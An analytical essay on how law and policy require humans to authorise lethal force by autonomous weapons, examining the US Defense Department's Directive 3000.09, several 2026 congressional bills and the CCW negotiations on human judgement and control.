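# Human authorisation of lethal force by autonomous systems: tests of imminence, necessity, discrimination and understanding

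## What is a lethal decision by a machine, and where can a human enter it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. One such weapon is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The US Navy put it into service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, reports that militaries typically aim these weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person watching who can step in. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as armies buy weapons that roam, work in swarms and use artificial intelligence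 to recognise a wider range of targets.

The US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. Since 2013 states have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of arms. Many rules and proposals require a human to authorise lethal force, meaning that an identified person permits it, either for one attack or for a defined class of attacks. Four further tests recur in law and ethics: whether the threat is imminent, whether killing is necessary, whether the system can tell lawful targets from other people, and whether it understands that it is killing.

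### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to look for a mobile rocket launcher with a crew of three. Military staffs call this dynamic targeting, because nobody knows in advance where the launcher is. The US Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) divides it into steps named find, fix, track, target and engage. Soldiers call the whole sequence the kill chain. A slightly different division is more useful for working out who decides.

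The first step is detection, in which the drone's camera registers a warm object the size of a truck. A machine does this in any modern weapon, though a person has chosen where it searches.

The next step is to identify the warm object, which could be a launcher or a fire engine. An analyst can study the picture, or software can compare it with a target profile, a stored description such as the shape, heat pattern or radar signature of a type of vehicle. Italy entered a reservation on this point when NATO (2016) issued its targeting doctrine. It held that, for dynamic targets, forces obtain positive identification in the "fix" step, before anyone decides on the target and the means of attack.

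Selection is the choice of a particular target, such as one launcher rather than another parked beside it. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on this step, but Sari argues that selection is a series of steps. Staff officers start with a pool of candidates and apply operational and legal criteria until a few remain. A weapon has far less computing power than a headquarters, so it is used late in the process, usually to compare sensor data with a profile that people wrote. On this account, humans make part of the selection even when a drone is fully autonomous, because they specified what it should look for.

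A commander may approve an attack long before it happens. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes planning for scheduled targets 72 to 96 hours ahead. The joint force commander approves the missions, and the commander of the air forces then delegates the authority to attack to the crews, who must still follow the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force). Dynamic targets leave much less time for these steps. If the drone is autonomous, a human approves its mission before launch, but nobody approves an attack on this particular launcher and these three people.

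Machines took over firing before the other steps, and with the least controversy. Software can time the shot and steer the missile onto a target that a person has chosen.

An operator's last chance to intervene is to abort the attack. If a missile has a data link, the operator can divert it when, for example, a bus pulls up beside the target, but without a link the missile cannot be called back. The weapon can also abort some attacks itself. US policy requires a weapon to break off or get further input from the operator if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended.

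The user of an autonomous weapon therefore decides on force further in advance than with older weapons, and on assumptions about what the scene will look like later (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*). The user will not necessarily know the exact target, place or moment. Lawyers disagree about the legal consequences. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins at activation, so the commander must judge at that point whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it runs. Sari answers that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object under attack, and that nobody can fully discharge it at activation because that target has not yet been identified. If he is right, some of the verification has to happen later, when the machine may be the only thing there to do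 it. The ICRC insists that humans must make the legal determinations themselves, so the dispute is ultimately about whether a machine's matching of a profile can count as part of a human's compliance.

### Four kinds of system

The US definitions are the most detailed in common use. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, is intended to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. For example, the gunner of a Javelin anti-tank missile locks it onto a tank and fires, and the missile then steers itself. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones already selected and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control of selection.

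A weapon that selects its own target is autonomous, whether or not anyone is watching. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives on the radar. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, but Harpy selects the particular radar.

Phalanx is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, meaning that a human can watch and stop it but it does not need approval to fire. In automatic operation it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input. It works this way because a crew that had to approve each shot at an incoming missile might well be too late.

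A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the attack to people or other systems. US forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System, which marks possible targets in imagery and other data for staff to review. Many more such systems are in development. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically or aid tactical decisions. Officials on six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the product after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Both Sari and the ICRC distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous weapons because the software applies no force. However, the software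 may detect and identify possible targets, and do most of the work of narrowing them down, before a person sees anything.

Governments define autonomous weapons differently. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions. The Dutch one covers only weapons whose attack no human can stop after launch, and a Chinese one also requires that termination be impossible, so neither would cover Phalanx. France described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems that "do not currently exist". The ICRC, by contrast, counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon excludes mines from its directive. A government can therefore sincerely support a ban on autonomous weapons, as it defines them, without giving up anything it owns or plans to buy. In the United States, Tan (2026), in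 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a simpler vocabulary. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until that person acts, as with Javelin, and "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it, as with Phalanx. A human is "out of the loop" if they can neither authorise nor stop an attack once the weapon is running, as with Harpy. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, sorted weapons under these labels in a 2012 report, and they have remained in use, though the Pentagon's directive contains none of them.

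The labels describe a person's position but not what that person approved. If a commander orders an attack on a particular formation of twelve enemy tanks, the formation is a specific target group under the US definitions. The weapon she uses can therefore be semi-autonomous, and she is "in the loop" even if she has looked closely at only one of the tanks. If she instead orders an attack on any tank of a certain model that enters a valley before six o'clock, the target is a general type, so a weapon that carries out the order is autonomous and she may be "out of the loop". But she has still authorised a definite class of attacks, limited in space and time, and if only twelve tanks come the result may be the same. A ship's captain who switches the Phalanx gun to automatic approves less than the commander does in either case. He approves only its activation, and the gun will then fire at anything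 that flies at the ship and fits the profile.

People also use "in the loop" to refer to different decisions. Israel has told other states that humans always decide, since a person always chooses to use the weapon. By that definition, a human is always in the loop. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, takes a similar but more conditional view, concluding that weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, provided that humans follow steps like NATO's and make the critical decisions about when and how to employ the system. Critics focus on the end of the sequence, when force is applied. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, concerns attacks in which the people who decide leave the specific times and places of force to sensors and algorithms. Roorda and Article 36 could both be accurately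 describing the same weapon. It is therefore more informative to say who gave the authorisation, whether it covered one target, a group, a class or an activation, how long before the strike it was given, and whether anyone could still have called the strike off, than to say that a human was in the loop.

### Three bodies of law and four tests

Whether a killing is lawful depends on which law governs it, and there are three candidates.

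The law on when states may use force governs the decision to strike another country at all, and offers little guidance on which soldier a drone may hit. The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it.

International humanitarian law governs how parties fight in an armed conflict, and it binds both sides whoever started it. Attackers may attack only combatants and military objectives. They must refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (the rule of proportionality), and they must take precautions, including verifying targets. Boulanin and colleagues found that this law does not specify in general how much a human must do. Some states and experts interpret it as regulating effects, so that any mix of people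 and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Others think it also requires humans to make certain judgements.

Human rights law protects the right to life and sets the limits on force in policing and outside hostilities. It still applies in wartime, but courts generally interpret it in light of humanitarian law for killings during hostilities.

Under the imminence test, lethal force is allowed only against a threat that is about to materialise. A threat that has passed, or one that might arise next month, does not qualify.

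The necessity test rules out killing when a less harmful means, such as arrest, would achieve the same lawful purpose. It differs from "military necessity", which concerns the force needed to defeat an enemy within the limits of humanitarian law.

A system meets the discrimination test if it reliably separates lawful targets from protected people and objects. The test is based on the legal rule of distinction, which binds the people who attack.

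The understanding test would require the system to grasp that its action will kill and what that means. The test is an ethical proposal, not an established legal rule.

| Test | Law on when states may use force | International humanitarian law | Human rights law in policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Applies to a state that claims self-defence before an attack has begun; states dispute how near the attack must be | No general requirement: a combatant may ordinarily be attacked without posing an imminent threat | Applies: a suspect who poses no imminent threat to life may not be killed |
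| Necessity | Applies: the state must need force to defend itself | No general duty to capture a combatant instead of killing, though some lawyers argue for one | Applies: officers may kill only if nothing less would protect life |
| Discrimination | Leaves the choice of individual targets to the other two bodies of law | Applies, as the rule of distinction | Applies in another form: officers may direct lethal force only at the person who poses the threat |
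| Understanding | Not an established rule | Not an established rule | Not an established rule |

The difference in the imminence row matters most in practice. In an armed conflict, an enemy soldier asleep in barracks is ordinarily a lawful target unless he is hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness). The police can never lawfully target a murder suspect asleep at home, however dangerous he may be when awake. Civilians in a war fall in between, because they are immune from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A uniform doesn't settle which column applies, since soldiers who put down a riot in occupied territory may be doing police work, and the stricter limits then apply to them.

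The bottom row contains no law, but official texts do use the word "understanding". Taddeo and Blanchard quote a British definition under which an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". This is a condition for calling a machine autonomous, not for letting it kill, and the machine would have to understand its orders rather than death. The ethical case against machine killing need not depend on how well the machine performs. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than human soldiers do. Taddeo and Blanchard describe a related objection from human dignity, that it is wrong to hand the decision to a machine, however sophisticated. That objection might still apply to a machine that understood killing.

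## What must a human approve under United States policy and the bills in Congress?

United States policy requires senior officials to approve most new types of autonomous weapon before the armed forces get them, and it requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for judgement. It does not require a human to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. In 2026 several members of Congress tried to write that policy into law or tighten it, but Congress had apparently passed none of their proposals by early December.

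### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The central rule of Directive 3000.09, the 2023 US policy that defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, is that the design of both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Because the rule concerns what the design allows, a drone can comply if its commander can confine it to an area, a period and a kind of target, even if nobody looks at the particular truck it selects. The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement.

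The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness is partly deliberate. US officials have told other states that the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and the function, and that human judgement need not mean manual control. With Phalanx, the captain may exercise that judgement when he switches the gun to automatic. With a drone that hunts a rocket launcher, the judgement might be the commander's choice of area, hours and target profile, or an analyst's look at the picture just before impact. The directive leaves the Pentagon to decide which judgement is required.

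The policy is more specific about senior review. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, three people must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US officer. The weapon needs a second approval before it reaches troops, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. These officials approve a type of weapon for a type of use, perhaps years before anyone fires it, so they cannot know whom it will kill.

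The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review if they have no autonomous mode, so the army can buy a missile like Javelin without it. Supervised weapons like Phalanx are exempt when they defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or massed attack. The exemptions also cover supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. None of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers attacks on people, so a weapon designed to select people by itself would have to go through the review. The directive does not forbid such a weapon. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive all but the legal part of the review.

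### Is the directive still in force?

Directive 3000.09 appears to remain in force after three documents from 2026 that might have displaced it: the Pentagon's January memorandum on speeding up its use of AI, a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April, according to Bloomberg, and a presidential memorandum of June. The best evidence is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026). Its draft of 15 July, which is later than all three documents, provides that its rules are "in addition to" the guidance under the directive. The Arms Control Association's article, in an issue for July and August, also treats the directive's review as an existing process. Doctrine would also be an odd way to repeal the directive, because it guides staffs in planning attacks and does not set policy on which weapons the Pentagon may build.

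This evidence is indirect and does not show how strictly officials apply the directive. The Pentagon can also replace the directive without a vote in Congress, and the drafters of the House bill allowed for that by adding "or any successor regulation". Change may also come from Congress, as the House version of the annual defence bill would require updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* in Inside Unmanned Systems.

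### The proposals of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in March. Three months later, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced a much longer bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Senator Adam Schiff of California followed within a week with the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. Representatives Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs introduced the House bill. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the push for legislation to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company.

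None of these bills had much chance of passing alone. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that Gillibrand's bill had no cosponsors when she announced it, and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes the act every year to set defence policy, so it is the usual route for such measures. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027.

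| Text | Human act required | One attack or a class? | Exemptions | Waiver | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment"; senior officials approve new autonomous weapons | Officials approve a type of weapon; no duty to approve each attack | From senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised local defence, supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles, non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need; legal review stays | Auditable technology and data sources |
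| Slotkin's bill | "Appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" over lethal force | Either could suffice | None listed | Secretary personally, for up to a year, renewable | Notices to Congress about waivers |
| Gillibrand's bill | Senior official approves deployment in writing; identified people answer for each application | Class, except that an operator selects the targets of semi-autonomous weapons | From its ban: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised local defence, interception of surface-to-air missiles, non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment | None for the Secretary; Congress can authorise a named system | Logs good enough for investigation and after-action review |
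| HALO Act | Designated commander exercises "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | Either: "each engagement or class of engagements" | From senior review only, on the directive's pattern, with a limit for populated areas | None in its rules on design, command and review | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions |
| House bill | "Oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal use; second source for targets during the first five years | Either for the decision to use the system; each target for the second source | Missile defence and interception of incoming weapons | None | Names of those responsible; one report to Congress |
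| Senate committee text | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment"; design enables "ultimate human responsibility" | Either could suffice | None in the Arms Control Association's account | None in the same account | Target selection data and logic; a store of incident reports |

### What sponsors promised and what they drafted

Senator Slotkin's office announced a ban on "firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization" in *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). The prohibition itself bars the Pentagon from using AI to apply lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", and does not contain the word "authorization".

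The two formulas can give different results. Suppose a major sets a drone's target profile to rocket launchers, chooses its search area and sends it out, while a sergeant watches its video and can abort the attack. The drone finds a launcher and destroys it. The Pentagon could argue that the strike met Slotkin's standard because the major exercised judgement in setting the profile and area, and the sergeant supervised. Yet neither approved an attack on that launcher and its crew. The press release would be accurate only if launching the drone counts as authorising whatever it later attacks.

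Slotkin's wording is still stricter than the directive's in one respect, because it includes the word "supervision" and the directive's central phrase does not. Nobody can supervise a weapon like Harpy, in the ordinary sense of the word, once it has flown off with no link to its operators. A court or a Pentagon lawyer might decide that careful planning is supervision enough, but with the added word, someone would at least have to make that argument.

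*Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, understates the scope of her bill. It describes a prohibition on "Offensive Fully Autonomous Weapons", but the bill would prohibit the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using any autonomous weapon, offensive or defensive, outside a short list of exceptions. The exceptions cover supervised weapons that protect crewed platforms and occupied bases, but not the supervised defence of uncrewed ships and vehicles, which the directive exempts from senior review. If the navy wanted an uncrewed patrol boat to shoot down incoming drones by itself, it would generally have to ask Congress first.

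González, a critic quoted in *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. That is fair for AI as a whole, since all the bills would let the Pentagon use it for most military work, including recommending targets. It is also fair for Slotkin's rule on weapons, which mostly repeats a standard the Pentagon already claims to meet. For autonomous weapons, however, Gillibrand's bill does contain a ban.

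### What exactly the human approves

The House bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever the armed forces decide to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system for an "intentionally lethal purpose". Because the drafters wrote "or", a person who watches a weapon without approving anything may satisfy the clause. The clause also concerns the decision to *use* a system, which a commander might make once for a whole night's operations. A neighbouring clause requires the Pentagon to identify each person responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force. The drafters evidently expected somebody to authorise it, but they did not specify whether that person authorises a strike, a mission or an activation.

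The word "intentionally" may narrow the clause further. An officer who sends a weapon against a radar might say that she intended to destroy the radar, and that its operator's death was foreseeable but not intended. Autonomous weapons today often attack equipment with people in or near it, so this reading could exclude many deaths from the rule.

The same bill's second-source rule is much stricter, but it would lapse five years after enactment, leaving the looser clause in place. Until then, a commander or operator would have to verify "any target" with a secondary source or with data that AI did not exclusively generate. A person can do that for a launcher that an analyst has already found. A weapon that picks its target after launch has no particular target to verify beforehand, so on a literal reading the rule would bar such weapons unless a person checked each target during the flight.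 The Pentagon would probably argue that verifying the class of target is enough. How much a second source helps with discrimination depends on how independent it is.

The HALO Act is more exact about classes. The Pentagon would have to identify a designated commander who is accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed to choosing the target. The weapon's design would have to limit its actions, its targets, and where and for how long it operates, and the weapon could not widen those limits "without explicit human authorization". So a commander who approved attacks on one model of tank in a valley until six o'clock would not have to approve each tank, but the weapon could not attack trucks, enter the next valley or continue past six without further authorization.

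The Act's definition of the designated commander weakens the scheme. This commander is the "highest ranking" commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a four-star general at a headquarters on another continent, yet the Act requires this person to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". A captain who knows the area might be accountable in practice, but she doesn't meet the definition.

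The Act also defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human help, whereas the directive's wording is "select and engage". A missile that steers itself to a tank its gunner chose engages the tank without further help. If the missile uses AI to steer, it could be semi-autonomous under one of the Act's definitions and autonomous under another, and it might lose the exemption from senior review that the drafters seem to have meant for it.

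Gillibrand's bill requires approval much earlier, before deployment. An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve each "high-consequence" application in writing. The approval follows tests and a legal review, and the official must have a record of the system's intended targets and known limits. This requirement covers more than the directive's review because it includes software that only recommends targets, such as the Maven Smart System. Someone must also have the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override each application. *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), a summary in Small Wars Journal, has a title that describes the bill loosely. The bill requires an accountable person somewhere in the chain, but a supervised gun on a ship could still fire without anyone approving the shot.

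Her bill may also cover more weapons than she intended. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the ban, but every exemption requires the Secretary to certify that the weapon has passed legal review, testing and other conditions. Read literally, the bill would require the Secretary to certify an ordinary homing missile to Congress before fielding it, even though an operator selects every target. This would create a large administrative burden for the weapons that raise the least doubt about human control.

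### When the link fails

The difference between approving one target and approving a class of targets matters most when jamming cuts the link to the operator. The HALO Act requires armed uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lose contact with their operators, they cannot select and attack targets that an authorised human has not "previously selected". A drone may therefore finish an attack on a particular launcher that its operator chose on screen before the link dropped, but the rule would seem to stop it from attacking a second launcher that it finds afterwards and that nobody has seen.

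The wording is ambiguous, however. It lists individual targets and specific groups, and then "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has previously selected. A lawyer could read this to mean that an operator may select a whole class before launch, such as mobile launchers of a given model. The drone could then attack the second launcher, since it belongs to a type that a person chose. Read this way, the clause mostly restates the limits that the commander set before launch. If selecting a class is not enough, the clause would make autonomy much less useful under jamming, and operating under jamming is one of the main reasons to want autonomy. The sponsors could settle this by specifying whether selecting a class counts.

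### Exceptions, waivers and human error rates

The House bill exempts missile-defence systems and others that intercept incoming weapons from all of its new duties, including the duty to identify who is responsible. The HALO Act exempts supervised local defence only from senior review, so its duties on command and records still apply where the system uses AI. Even this exemption ends if the weapon's firing zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The review must then certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. A gun would need this certification to protect a base inside a city, but not to protect a ship in open ocean.

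Slotkin's bill would let the Secretary of Defense waive the requirement of human judgement for a particular system for up to a year, and then renew the waiver. The Secretary could not delegate the decision, and would have to certify that extraordinary national-security circumstances require the waiver and that the system's probability of producing "a result inconsistent with commander intent" is no higher than the documented error rate of trained human operators doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions. Congress would receive notice within five days.

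In effect, a machine that errs no more often than people could kill without the human judgement that the bill otherwise requires. To make the comparison, the Pentagon would need records of how often people make the same mistakes in the same conditions, and a new kind of weapon may have no human equivalent to measure. A single error rate would also count a missed tank and a destroyed ambulance equally, unless the testers weighted them differently. And because the benchmark is the commander's intent, a system that carried out a mistaken order to attack a wedding party would still meet it. The comparison is still a safeguard, because the Secretary could not rely on urgency alone.

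Gillibrand's bill would give the decision to Congress. The Secretary would have to submit a request before fielding any autonomous weapon that the bill does not exempt. The request would have to explain why semi-autonomous weapons cannot do the job, limit the area, time and class of targets, and describe how the system will satisfy distinction and proportionality. Congress would then have to enact a joint resolution naming the system and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years. To speed up the process, the bill gives committees 20 days and limits Senate debate to ten hours. Congress could still authorise a weapon that attacks without a person approving the individual target, because the request need only describe the judgement that people will exercise "even if the system operates autonomously during the engagement phase".

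### The Senate committee's text and its prospects

The committee's draft has the broadest backing of the proposals. According to the Arms Control Association, it mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and takes substantial parts from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, the version the committee works from. Slotkin took this as a sign that the idea was no longer controversial, and told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that members wanted "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits".

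The draft would turn the directive's main phrase into a statutory duty to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the directive only requires a design that allows people to exercise it. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control if it fails, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also write the existing senior review into law. But it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it does not require a person to approve each attack.

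The committee assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could make it hard for the office to examine a growing number of autonomous weapons.

The draft stalled for reasons largely unrelated to AI. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that the Senate's 50 to 46 vote to open debate on 14 July fell short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* explains that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, objected to President Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall funding. The House passed its own version on 22 July. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a combined bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National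 Security Outlook* (2026). That seems to have remained true in early December, as Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes a 3 December Pentagon memo that sets out plans to work with Congress that month on legislation for a new autonomous warfare command.

If the two chambers do not agree before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors must start again, though they might then be better placed. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Reed co-wrote the original language and, as chair, would control the committee's draft.

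### Should Congress set a minimum?

The main argument for a statute is that the Pentagon can change or cancel its own directive. A future secretary could drop the senior review, or narrow it to cover few weapons, without asking anyone outside the department. Congress could repeal a statutory minimum too, but only by a public vote. A statute can also create duties to outsiders, such as notifying Congress, and require records that show investigators who approved what. In a statement about her bill, quoted by NOTUS, Gillibrand warned that the Pentagon was "moving toward deploying" very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". That is an overstatement, because the directive does set guardrails, but they are under the department's own control.

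Slotkin's central clause may achieve little, because it would put an undefined phrase into law. The Pentagon could still decide what "appropriate" requires, and judges are unlikely to supply a definition, since US courts have generally declined to review military targeting. This objection has less force against duties that an inspector can check, such as the HALO Act's records of operators' actions or Gillibrand's written approvals, because the inspector can establish that a record is missing without settling what "appropriate" means.

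People who prefer flexible judgement point out that no single human act suits every weapon. A pilot can usually approve each missile, but a sailor can't approve each burst from Phalanx, so a rule written for one would be useless or dangerous for the other. The pace of war makes this harder. Small Wars Journal, drawing on *The Economist*, reports that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000 in the near future, a rate "beyond human scope". If law required a person to examine each target, US forces would either give up much of that capacity or approve targets too fast for the approval to mean anything.

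Supporters of a minimum can answer that the bills already deal with most of this. The bills exempt fast defence from some or all of their duties, and approval of a class of targets covers cases where a person has no time to consider each one. It is not obvious that the law should give way to allow attacks on 5,000 targets. Small Wars Journal itself concludes that either the military demand or the safeguard will have to yield. Under a flexible standard, someone would still have to make that choice, but out of public view. If nobody can examine that many targets, commanders might reasonably attack fewer, or approve only classes narrow enough for them to understand.

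A law could set definite requirements without making a human approve every attack, which the flexible side rightly says would be unworkable. It could require a named officer to fix the targets, area and period before launch, require the weapon to stop at those limits, and require a record of both. The HALO Act comes closest. For it to work, its sponsors would have to replace the "highest ranking" officer with the one who makes the decision, and settle whether a drone that has lost contact may attack any member of an approved class.

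## What have states agreed internationally about human control?

States have agreed that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and that the lawful use of autonomous weapons requires human judgement and control. They have not put either point into a treaty on autonomous weapons, and none of the texts they have drafted together appears to require a human to approve each attack. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to work out "an instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

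### From a principle to a draft

Most of this work has taken place under the CCW, a 1980 convention to which states add protocols on particular weapons. The existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. They first discussed autonomous weapons in informal meetings of experts, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

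In 2019 the parties endorsed a set of guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. This principle assigns responsibility for an attack but doesn't specify who must approve it. If a commander sends out a drone and it destroys a launcher that nobody has looked at, the principle is satisfied because the commander is still responsible.

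In 2023 the parties asked for something more detailed and gave the group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to an official United Nations report (2025). The group could therefore draft rules without anyone conceding that they would become law. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. He issued versions on 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, both listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. He had told delegates in March that the second revision would go into his draft of the final report, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and he circulated that draft on 7 July.

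### What the formula asks for

The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains the formula at the centre of the talks. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed, it provides, to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should ensure it through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as they concern the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets;
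- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing the parameters of its mission without a human, for example by learning as it operates;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
- confinement to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

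None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. The second limits the number of attacks a weapon can undertake "autonomously", which would be pointless if a human had to authorise every one. The human legal assessment could take place before launch. The words "and/or" make even the ability to intervene optional, so a weapon with no data link, like Harpy, could comply by destroying itself when its time runs out.

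Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt rocket launchers in one valley for three hours, limits it to two attacks, and sets it to self-destruct afterwards. Jamming cuts the link after ten minutes. The drone then finds a launcher and kills its crew of three. If the commander had good reason to expect no civilians in the valley, this attack could satisfy every measure on the list, even though nobody knew about that launcher when the drone took off.

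The word "context-appropriate" leaves the amount of control open, much as "appropriate levels" does in the Pentagon's directive. The chair asked delegations whether the term acknowledges that people may sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects and engages a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that a few observers at a consultation in January 2026 opposed that reading and urged that humans always retain judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions. Others objected that a weapon could still alter its mission by itself as long as the change was not "significant".

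The December text also contains firmer rules, which prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. These prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The last one may still be useful because it gives commanders a specific question to answer before they activate a weapon, namely whether they know what it will do in the circumstances.

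### What the final report kept

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. By then the formula had become "control and human judgment". In the earlier wording "human" could describe both nouns, but in the new one it describes only the second. Greece preferred the earlier wording and accepted the change because the text clarifies that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. (The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so the exact words may differ slightly.)

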